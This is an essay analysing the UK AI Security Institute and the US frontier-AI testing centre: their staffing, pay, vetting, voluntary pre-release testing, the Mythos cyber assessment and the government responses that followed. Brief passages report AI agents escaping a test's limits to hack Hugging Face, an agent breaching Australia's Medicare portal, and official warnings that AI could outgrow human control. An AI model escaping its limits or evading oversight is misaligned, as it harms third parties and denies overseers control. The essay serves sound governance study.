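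The New York Times reports that the institute pays everyone except senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and that many staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Even a $2 million package would be about ten times the institute's maximum, and no allowance that a finance ministry would plausibly approve could close that gap. The institute can offer the work itself, with access to models before their release, plenty of computing power and a chance to influence government. That probably attracts mainly people who already worry about AI risk, which helps with commitment but gives sceptics a reason to question the institute's advice.

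### Nationality and vetting

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. Both rules are on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

Security vetting undoes some of this openness because it depends on how long someone has lived in the UK. Not every role needs vetting, but the institute tells applicants that Security Check clearance, which many of its posts need, usually requires at least two years of recent residence, and it asked for five in the August 2026 advert. Developed Vetting, the highest level it lists, usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco can start work on a model but may have to wait years to see the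 secret intelligence that would show whether a capability matters to a real attacker. For the deputy director post, the institute considered only applicants who already held clearance, which ruled out most people who had never worked in or near government.

### Staff numbers and departures

DSIT reported in its latest annual report that the institute had over 100 technical staff, up from 14 at the taskforce (DSIT, 2026). The institute gave its total staff as around 250 in its spring 2026 advert, so well over a hundred may work in policy, operations and other roles. It is now large for a government research team but makes up only about 7% of DSIT's core headcount of 3,648.

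It is harder to establish how many people the institute loses each year, because DSIT didn't separate it from the rest of the core department in its turnover figures. Across the department, 12.8% of staff left in 2025–26, slightly fewer than the year before. About half of them moved elsewhere in government, and 6.3% of staff left the civil service altogether. At the 12.8% rate, a body of 250 people would lose about 32 a year. But most of the department's staff are career officials, and researchers who can multiply their pay by changing employer could easily be leaving faster.

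UK AISI's leaders have turned over quickly and came from varied backgrounds. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was a technology investor who had backed Anthropic early and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had come from DeepMind. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ before he replaced Oliver Ilott as head.

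By the end of November 2026, two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had taken over Beaumont's interim post (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Irving had announced that he was returning to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit research organisation there, while continuing to advise the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung would give up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. In October the institute invited expressions of interest in a research director post.

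None of these departures was to an AI company, but a move by an adviser outside the institute caused a row. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a senior job at Anthropic in 2026 while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, described the job as a global lobbying role and a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Three days later, Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he had stepped down as chair.

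For civil servants, the safeguard is the Business Appointment Rules, which restrict how former officials and their new employers can use inside knowledge. Restrictions can last two years for the most senior staff and one year for everyone else. DSIT received 33 applications under the rules in 2025–26, approved all of them and attached conditions to 12. Those figures don't show whether the rules are lax, since people may not apply for jobs they expect the department to refuse. A team that recruits from AI companies will have some members who expect to return, and its independence depends partly on how seriously the department takes the conditions it sets.

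### Whether a specialist enclave helps the rest of government

The institute is an enclave, a unit inside an ordinary department with its own rules on hiring and pay. The obvious defence is that the government could not have recruited these specialists any other way. The institute grew from 14 researchers to more than 100 in under three years, at salaries that the normal framework wouldn't have allowed. Specialists also want colleagues who can check their work. If the government had spread 100 of them across 20 departments, each department would have had five, probably without access to unreleased models or the computers to test them.

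Concentrating specialists in one institute also gives it credibility with companies, which have little reason to show an unreleased model to officials who can't test it. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The New York Times. Its researchers report the weaknesses they find, and the companies try to fix them. The institute has no regulatory power, so companies cooperate largely because they respect its staff. Its £360 million of government backing also helps, because it pays for a good deal of computing.

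Irving's account also suggests that an enclave can reduce the resistance around it. In *Reflections on AISI*, the post announcing his departure, he wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, and that officials who used their freedom to produce results tended to receive more of it. At first he spent about 80% of his advising time on narrow technical questions, but by the end he spent about 80% on broad advice across the research teams. Some of his favourite experiences were meetings between machine learning researchers and civil servants, lawyers and policy specialists. Irving writes warmly about the institute and was recruiting for it in the same post, but the Commission gives a similar account of officials earning freedom through results.

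That history also illustrates the main argument against enclaves. If an office must succeed before it gains the freedom to hire specialists, an office that has never had any cannot show the success it needs. The Commission has extended Class Approvals to other bodies, but there is no sign yet that this hiring exception has reached the policy teams who draft submissions. Even inside the institute, non-technical staff are hired under the ordinary nationality rules, and candidates for deputy director went through the standard civil service assessment.

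Pay probably also discourages researchers from moving between departments. About half of those who leave DSIT go to another part of government, which is how a department's knowledge usually spreads. A level 7 researcher who moved to a policy job elsewhere at the same base salary would give up £70,395 a year. A few might do it, but the loss works against the government's aim of having technical people in more of its offices.

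Laura Gilbert saw the problem from another specialist unit, the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which she ran and which builds AI tools for public services. Civil Service World's *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* reports the unit's move into the same department as the institute. After leaving, Gilbert told Computing's *Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent* that the civil service has too few technical staff, so other officials understand neither the technology nor the people who build it. She described a culture so averse to risk that technical staff are better off building something and demonstrating it than waiting for permission. She recommended hiring more people who have built systems themselves and making them available to procurement officials while they draw up contracts. Gilbert was talking about buying and building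 software, and she now works for organisations that sell governments advice and tools. But her advice also applies to the invented case, where the drafter couldn't judge a sound test result.

She also had her engineers write blog posts about their work so that policy colleagues would trust and understand them. The institute can only partly copy this. It publishes much of its research, but for good security reasons it keeps a lot private or shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

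DSIT's figures suggest that capacity elsewhere is growing slowly. Digital, data and technology staff made up 3.6% of the civil service in March 2021 and 5.2% in March 2025, and the government wants 10% by 2030. Reaching that would take growth of about one percentage point a year, more than twice the recent pace. During 2025–26 DSIT raised its rating of the likelihood that it would fail to build enough skills, particularly digital ones, from "possible" to "likely", although it lowered the expected impact from high to medium. Its spending on consultants, whom it hires partly for skills it lacks, doubled from £52 million to £104 million, although the department also grew by absorbing other bodies.

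These numbers are only a rough guide, because most digital staff build websites and manage data, and few could assess a frontier model. Staff can also use AI without understanding its risks. In a staff survey, 57% of DSIT employees reported that AI tools saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27% across the civil service, but that gap could just as easily reflect the department's many technologists as anything its staff learned from the institute. Nobody appears to have measured whether policy officials who work near the institute judge technical evidence better than those who don't.

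Without that measurement, the best evidence is how the institute connects with the offices around it, which it employs people to do. Its Strategic Awareness team, where policy advisers work beside researchers, writes briefings for senior decision makers, and its technical programme managers must be able to discuss the work with other departments. These are the "gatekeepers" Cohen and Levinthal described. The most important was probably Leung, who was both chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so technical findings could reach Downing Street through one person without going through a chain of clearance. When she stepped back from both jobs, the government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

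An enclave that depends on a few such people can be very effective while they are there. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted the institute's letter to a committee of MPs and called the institute a "global asset" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A prime minister who reads the letter himself doesn't need a technically trained policy team to pass it on. Many smaller decisions never reach him and do depend on such a team, so the case against the enclave is stronger for those. The government has bought much of what Zahra and George called potential capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge. Its hiring and pay rules do much less to help other departments use that knowledge.

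## What the UK institute's findings changed

The institute's findings go to AI companies and ministers, and it can't compel either to act on them. The companies decide what to fix before they release a model, and ministers decide nearly everything else, from what warnings businesses receive to whether to introduce a bill in Parliament.

### Testing by consent

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. By April 2026 the institute had tested over 30 models and was suggesting ways for companies to strengthen their safeguards, according to a junior minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, citing DSIT's annual report.

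Neither number shows how many of the vulnerabilities companies fixed, or whether any company delayed a release because of a test. Still, people probably act on the institute's findings most often here. A finding about a safeguard flaw meets most of Weiss's conditions for instrumental use. The developer's engineers can understand it at once, they have to fix flaws before a launch anyway, and a public failure would embarrass the company. But the company makes the decision, has no legal duty to respond to the institute, and is the only party that fully knows what it did with the advice.

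Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates, records an exchange in May 2026 about the limits of this arrangement. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release work had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach was due for review. Narayan replied that some of those images were already illegal. The example is a little unfair to an institute that focuses on risks such as cyberattacks, but Dodds was right that voluntary tests don't guarantee a safe product.

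Companies have not always consented. Wired-Gov reports that in May 2024 a committee of MPs was concerned by suggestions that some developers had kept their models from the institute, despite their agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. The MPs wanted the next government to name them. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned the prime minister about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

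Cavanaugh and Camilleri relay reports that the White House asked AI companies that month to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days and was soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the invented example, where a company is three weeks from release, the same interruption would leave four days for the test, the report and the minister's decision.

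### The Mythos assessment

The institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 produced the clearest case of a finding that reached ministers quickly. The institute found Mythos substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), a news item from the technology industry's trade body. It also estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every four months, faster than it had previously thought.

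On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models were becoming capable of work that had required rare expertise. Liz Kendall was the technology secretary, whose department ran the institute, and Dan Jarvis was the security minister in the Cabinet Office. Quinn, a journalist, reports that they cited the institute's four-month estimate and told firms to adopt official guidance and use the services of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, wrote a parallel letter in the Financial Times.

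The chancellor also told banks to prepare for a major security event, according to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. That is weaker evidence of the institute's influence, because Anthropic had announced the model's abilities itself and the Treasury could have acted on that news alone. Kendall and Jarvis might have written without the institute too. The doubling time is better evidence, since it was the institute's own estimate and ministers put it in their letter.

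The government also began using similar models to defend itself. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre used frontier AI in internal hackathons to find over 400 flaws in public sector systems, which staff then patched. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that two pilot schemes helped to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws, though the two counts may overlap. These schemes are a sensible response to the Mythos tests, because a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, but neither article links them to the institute's assessment.

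Nearly all of this went through existing procedures. The NCSC already advised businesses, so ministers only had to urge them more strongly to follow its advice. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services such as energy and health, was already in Parliament. When an MP asked in May whether the government would amend it in response to the new models, Narayan said that the bill already covered data centres and that he would keep the matter under review, but by October he was promising amendments.

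This resembles what happened in the American cities, which kept a nudge far more often when it changed a letter they already sent. But politics would also lead to this result, because an open letter required almost nothing of the government and nothing of Anthropic, whereas a law on frontier models would place duties on some of the richest companies in the world.

### The promised AI bill

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised such a law, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government softened the commitment in that summer's King's Speech, which lists the bills it plans to introduce, saying only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 covered cybersecurity, police reform and facial recognition but had no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse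 UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

The government's main reason was that Britain should regulate most AI "at the point of use". This means the regulators that already oversee banks or hospitals also regulate the AI used there. Parliament adds powers where it finds a gap, as it did for some chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The argument is reasonable for a faulty medical tool, since the medical regulator knows how to recognise harm.

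The case for regulating AI by how it is used is much weaker for frontier AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This happened during testing, when there was no customer or use for a regulator to oversee. Chi Onwurah asked the government about the incident in the September letter, published by the House of Commons, that also criticised Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) raised a different objection, finding that no single body co-ordinates the many regulators involved and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

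Growth was another reason. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister then praised the institute for giving the government the best understanding of what models can do. In the Commons in May, Narayan had likewise listed the institute first among the government's steps to ensure responsible development. Ministers were using the institute's existence as part of their answer to people who wanted a law, which is close to what Weiss called symbolic use.

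A lack of evidence doesn't explain the missing bill. Ritchie argues that the 2024 pledge relied heavily on hypothetical abilities that models such as Mythos now have. On that account, the case for the bill has grown stronger since the pledge. The Mythos tests came only a month before the King's Speech, which was probably too late to add a major bill, but the government had been promising one for almost two years. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, was also fighting to stay in office that week.

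Andy Burnham replaced him in July. On 23 September Narayan (2026), now minister for AI, assured a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied sending cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before. Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

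Narayan set out the government's plans on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but the legislation he described was amendments to the cyber bill. They would deal with reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, reducing AI-driven risk in essential services and reviewing what had gone wrong. The institute, the NCSC and the culture department, now responsible for cyber policy, would work out how to contain AI agents that cause incidents.

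Recent events probably influenced these plans as much as the institute's tests did. An OpenAI agent had recently breached Australia's Medicare portal, and Narayan thought a similar major attack on the UK was "likely, if not inevitable". A cybersecurity executive quoted by Muncaster pointed out that much was still undecided, including which organisations would have to report, which models would count as "frontier" and what would count as an incident.

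### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, makes the most detailed case for a law and lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Seven of the committee's 11 MPs, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party, so opposition politics doesn't explain its criticisms.

The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but stressed that it is not a regulator. It said that while cooperation is voluntary, nothing guarantees that the institute will see a model before its launch, that companies will report incidents, or that anyone will act if official testers and a company disagree about a model's safety. The lack of guaranteed action could matter most in a crisis. If the institute found a model's safeguards inadequate and the developer disagreed, the developer could release the model anyway. The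 committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap, so a law giving the institute access to every model would not by itself require anyone to act on its findings.

The committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with research bodies informing the decision. This would leave the institute free to concentrate on evidence. But the MPs acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and they called for an international convention as well as domestic law.

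The committee's report should get a formal answer, unlike the institute's advice. By convention, governments reply to select committee reports within about two months, so this reply is due in January 2027. The convention isn't legally binding, but it obliges officials to write down the government's view of each recommendation.

### The letter to the prime minister

Eleven days after the committee's report, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told Burnham in a four-page letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of this speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that if development continued as it was, AI could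 outgrow people's ability to supervise and control it. They also warned that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

These passages describe the problem to the prime minister and leave the choice of remedy to him. The next day, 30 November, he read two of them to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, and promised to publish the letter that afternoon. He read out the directors' doubts along with their conclusion. He was less careful in his own statement in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), where he declared that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

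The response was quick and fairly broad. Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He proposed four guardrails:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
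- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might be embedded inside AI companies. He also asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its testing expertise to companies and other countries.

The letter is unlikely to have caused all this. It was dated Sunday 29 November, the day after Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the day before he appeared before the MPs. That was too little time to design a cabinet committee and an international agenda, and he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He told the MPs that his intervention came from the institute, the companies and other leaders, and, according to Byrne's transcript, added that even people in the AI companies had become worried.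 A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which Burnham said AI had probably assisted, also gave him a reason to act.

Most likely, the institute's earlier conversations with Downing Street helped to change the government's position, and the letter then gave Burnham a public justification for the change. That would count as both conceptual and symbolic use of the findings. The cabinet committee may be a more concrete result, because it could give ministers a regular place to consider the institute's next finding, provided that they keep meeting and put such findings on the agenda.

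Byrne told the prime minister that the guardrails echoed his committee's report, and they match it on incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham presented them as principles for an international agreement, and none of them gives a British body the right to obtain a model or stop its release.

The government made this omission explicit within a week. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He argued that if Britain legislated alone, it might lose access to the most advanced models and be left with rules but nobody to regulate. Days earlier the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm, though that would not necessarily require a law.

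Reynolds's argument is serious, because a company can launch elsewhere first and the UK is a modest share of the world market. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The September interruption supports each side in part. It happened without any British law, so declining to legislate doesn't secure access. But a law might not have prevented it, since the White House had made the request and American companies would have had to defy one government or the other.

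Absorptive capacity explains little of this refusal. Ministers had understood the institute's findings well enough to quote them, and Reynolds's stated reason concerned bargaining power. The refusal does show that the institute's access, which was meant to inform decisions about regulation, had become an argument against regulating. Constantin cites a report in The Guardian that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

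### Closeness and independence

The institute has reached ministers mainly through people and organisations close to them. Until September 2026 its most direct link was Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. When she gave up that dual role, she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office. The November letter shows that the institute could still reach the prime minister after she had stepped back. It is less clear whether this was because the channel had become secure or because AI was suddenly at the top of his agenda.

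The NCSC is another important channel. It has an established audience among businesses and public bodies, which the institute lacks, and it can turn a test result into practical advice on defence. It also receives reports of actual attacks, whereas the institute measures what models can do in tests. Burnham used both kinds of evidence on 30 November, telling MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

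The institute's ties to its own department were less stable. In his first week, Burnham split responsibility for technology policy across government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He abolished DSIT, and in September ministers admitted that parts of it still had no assigned place in government (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Narayan now works from both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department. On the day the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's letter, its website still described it as part of DSIT.

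The change probably helped the institute at the top, because the AI minister now attends cabinet. It may have hurt further down, where policy officials would have to work out which department they belonged to while turning findings into a bill. Parliament also had trouble reaching the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that nobody had confirmed its July request for a meeting until that week. The institute gave evidence to the committee in October.

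Critics can reasonably worry that the institute will avoid upsetting ministers or developers, because it depends on ministers for its budget and on developers for access to their models. Some of the politicians and advisers who shaped British AI policy have since taken jobs in the industry, including Clifford and Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls Sunak the "driving force" behind the Bletchley Park summit. Neither man tested models, so their moves don't discredit the institute's results, but the moves make it easier for opponents to dismiss its advice as the industry's own.

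The institute's public findings and its advice to government are some evidence, though weak, that it is independent of AI companies. It reported that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, and its directors were blunt with the prime minister about the limits of current safety methods. But Anthropic had already decided to hold Mythos back, and some AI companies were themselves asking governments to intervene on the pace of development. A public finding that a model was unsafe to release, when its company wanted to release it, would be much stronger evidence.

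The institute's closeness to companies and ministers brought it influence. It could not have assessed Mythos without Anthropic's consent, and without its links to ministers the result might have stayed in a technical report. But companies and ministers can also withdraw the access they grant. A statutory right to test models would make the institute less dependent on companies, though not on ministers, if companies continued to offer their models in Britain.

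Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could reduce the risk without waiting for a law by focusing more on work that doesn't need early access to models, such as setting requirements for British firms that test AI and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running model evaluations. Expanding this kind of work would make the institute harder to sideline, although they accept that some of it would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. It would not replace early access to dangerous models, which allowed the institute to give ministers its own assessment of Mythos in April.

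## The US testing centre and its loss of influence

Like the UK institute, the US centre tests frontier models with their developers' consent and can't make anyone act on the results. Its researchers have a strong reputation, and it has an office in Washington. But in 2026 it lost two directors in about three months, other agencies took the lead on work it was already doing, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations.

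The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, around the time Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

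### Voluntary agreements and 17 tasks

The centre has six small teams, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. One measures how well models find and exploit software flaws, and another measures their chemical and biological capabilities. The Frontier Assessment team compares American and foreign models and writes briefings for officials. The other three study the security of AI agents, test AI in real workplaces and manage agreements with companies and universities.

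Companies submit their models to the centre voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that on 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older two. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026), but that count does not show how anyone used the results. Within a week the department had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the old link first failed and then led to the centre's own site.

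Some of the centre's work feeds into an existing procedure. NIST reports that the centre supports the evaluation of AI systems during procurement, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Judging by the American city trials, this should be one of the more durable uses of the centre's expertise, because agencies buy software every year, whoever is in favour at the White House.

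The centre's wider mandate comes from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan gave the centre 17 tasks, including developing ways to measure AI systems, co-ordinating agencies, writing voluntary standards and analysing competition with other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the plan recommends actions but does not bind anyone to take them.

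America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that Congress has never written the centre into law. The centre therefore cannot demand access to a model, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it.

### Budget and staff

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because sources count different things. Congress appropriated $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, and for each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress gives a total of about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The table also includes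 proposed budgets. The administration's request appears in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing.

| Annual amount | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation, fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | FedScoop |
| About $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half the loan | Institute for Progress |
| $20 million | Amount in H.R. 9363, a bill to put the centre into law | FedScoop |
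| $26 million | Estimated cost of a "limited" centre | Institute for Progress |
| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal year 2027 | House Science Committee |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of an "equipped" centre | Institute for Progress |
| Close to $100 million | What the bill's sponsor thinks the centre needs | FedScoop |

The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the centre's funding has presumably been back to $10 million since October, unless it found another source.

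The Institute for Progress built its two estimates from the 17 tasks. A limited centre would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but have little time for industry or foreign partners. An equipped centre could do everything in the plan. About $52 million of the $84 million would go on the four main areas of work, the largest being the development of evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million. The rest would cover management, support staff, computing and contractors. The researchers assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone, which they admit is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. They also advocate for a bigger centre.

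Even the cheaper version costs almost twice the centre's highest annual funding. The administration's request was close to that version, and officials prepared it before Anthropic revealed Mythos.

The centre has few staff as well as little money. Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. If that comparison used the UK institute's total of around 250, the US centre had fewer than about 80. Its staff are well qualified. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, previously led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

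Recruiting more technical experts is difficult. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Congress in July that they could easily earn more in the private sector. The America First Policy Institute puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000. The centre also hires only US citizens, whereas the UK institute can recruit researchers of almost any nationality. When NIST last updated the centre's careers page, on 30 September, all six teams were "not hiring at this time".

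The centre's parent agency, NIST, also lost more than 700 jobs in the year after Trump returned to office, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). About 89 of those jobs were in its Information Technology Laboratory, which had 289 people left. They weren't the centre's own jobs, but the laboratory also works on AI, so the centre has fewer colleagues to borrow from.

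### Mythos and a four-day director

Federal officials had no set procedure for responding when Anthropic revealed Mythos in April. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hurriedly set up a task force while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still didn't have access to the model, although the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, was reportedly already using it.

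The institute says researchers had been warning for over a year that models were approaching this threshold. It argues that a properly funded centre would have given the government a permanent team to anticipate such developments. Funding alone might not have been enough, because someone in authority would still have had to read the centre's warnings and act on them before a crisis.

That same month the centre changed directors twice in a few days. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic. According to the press account, the White House forced him out four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk.

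The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

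The two accounts differ mainly on whether Burns had started and who made the decision. Neither suggests that anyone doubted his technical ability. The timing makes the quarrel with Anthropic a more likely explanation for the change than concern about his independence. That concern would have been fair, since a director who had just left Anthropic would have had to judge both his old employer and its rivals, but the department didn't raise it publicly. Either way, other researchers considering a move from an AI company to the centre could see how little protection the job offered.

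The White House may have become involved in the centre partly at the Commerce Department's invitation. In October a senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had asked two White House officials, Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed an order that gave the government a procedure for frontier models but put other agencies in charge of it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also requires them to design a voluntary scheme through which a developer could give the government access to such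 a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump explicitly ruled out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

Much of this resembles the testing that the centre already did. But Trump gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and told them to consult the Commerce Department, which the centre belongs to, through the director of NIST. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting several named officials, none of them from Commerce. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found that an earlier draft, from May, had left the commerce secretary out of the consultation. That draft had also allowed 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

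Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows what foreign hackers can already do, so it can judge how much a model would add to their abilities. It can also use classified information that a standards agency would rarely see. However, the order's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, and Trump created no equivalent procedure for the dangers that the centre's chemical and biological team works on.

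*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join. It also found that the order did not make clear who should do the technical work or how agencies would pay for some of the new tasks. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The centre has some part in it, but outsiders can't tell how large without the text.

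The centre's small budget may have counted against it, but competition among senior officials explains the division of work better. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had gained influence over AI partly because he had warned the White House chief of staff about the danger Mythos posed to banks. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Fall was holding technical meetings. These officials disagreed about who should respond to Mythos and how quickly, and nothing in the account suggests that any of them had failed to understand what it could do.

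Technical knowledge was also leaving the White House. Axios reported that Sriram Krishnan, one of the architects of Trump's AI policy, and Cairncross's head of policy were about to leave. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that gutting agencies was undermining trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. A shortage of capacity may well affect how the order works in practice, even if it doesn't explain why Trump gave the centre a minor role.

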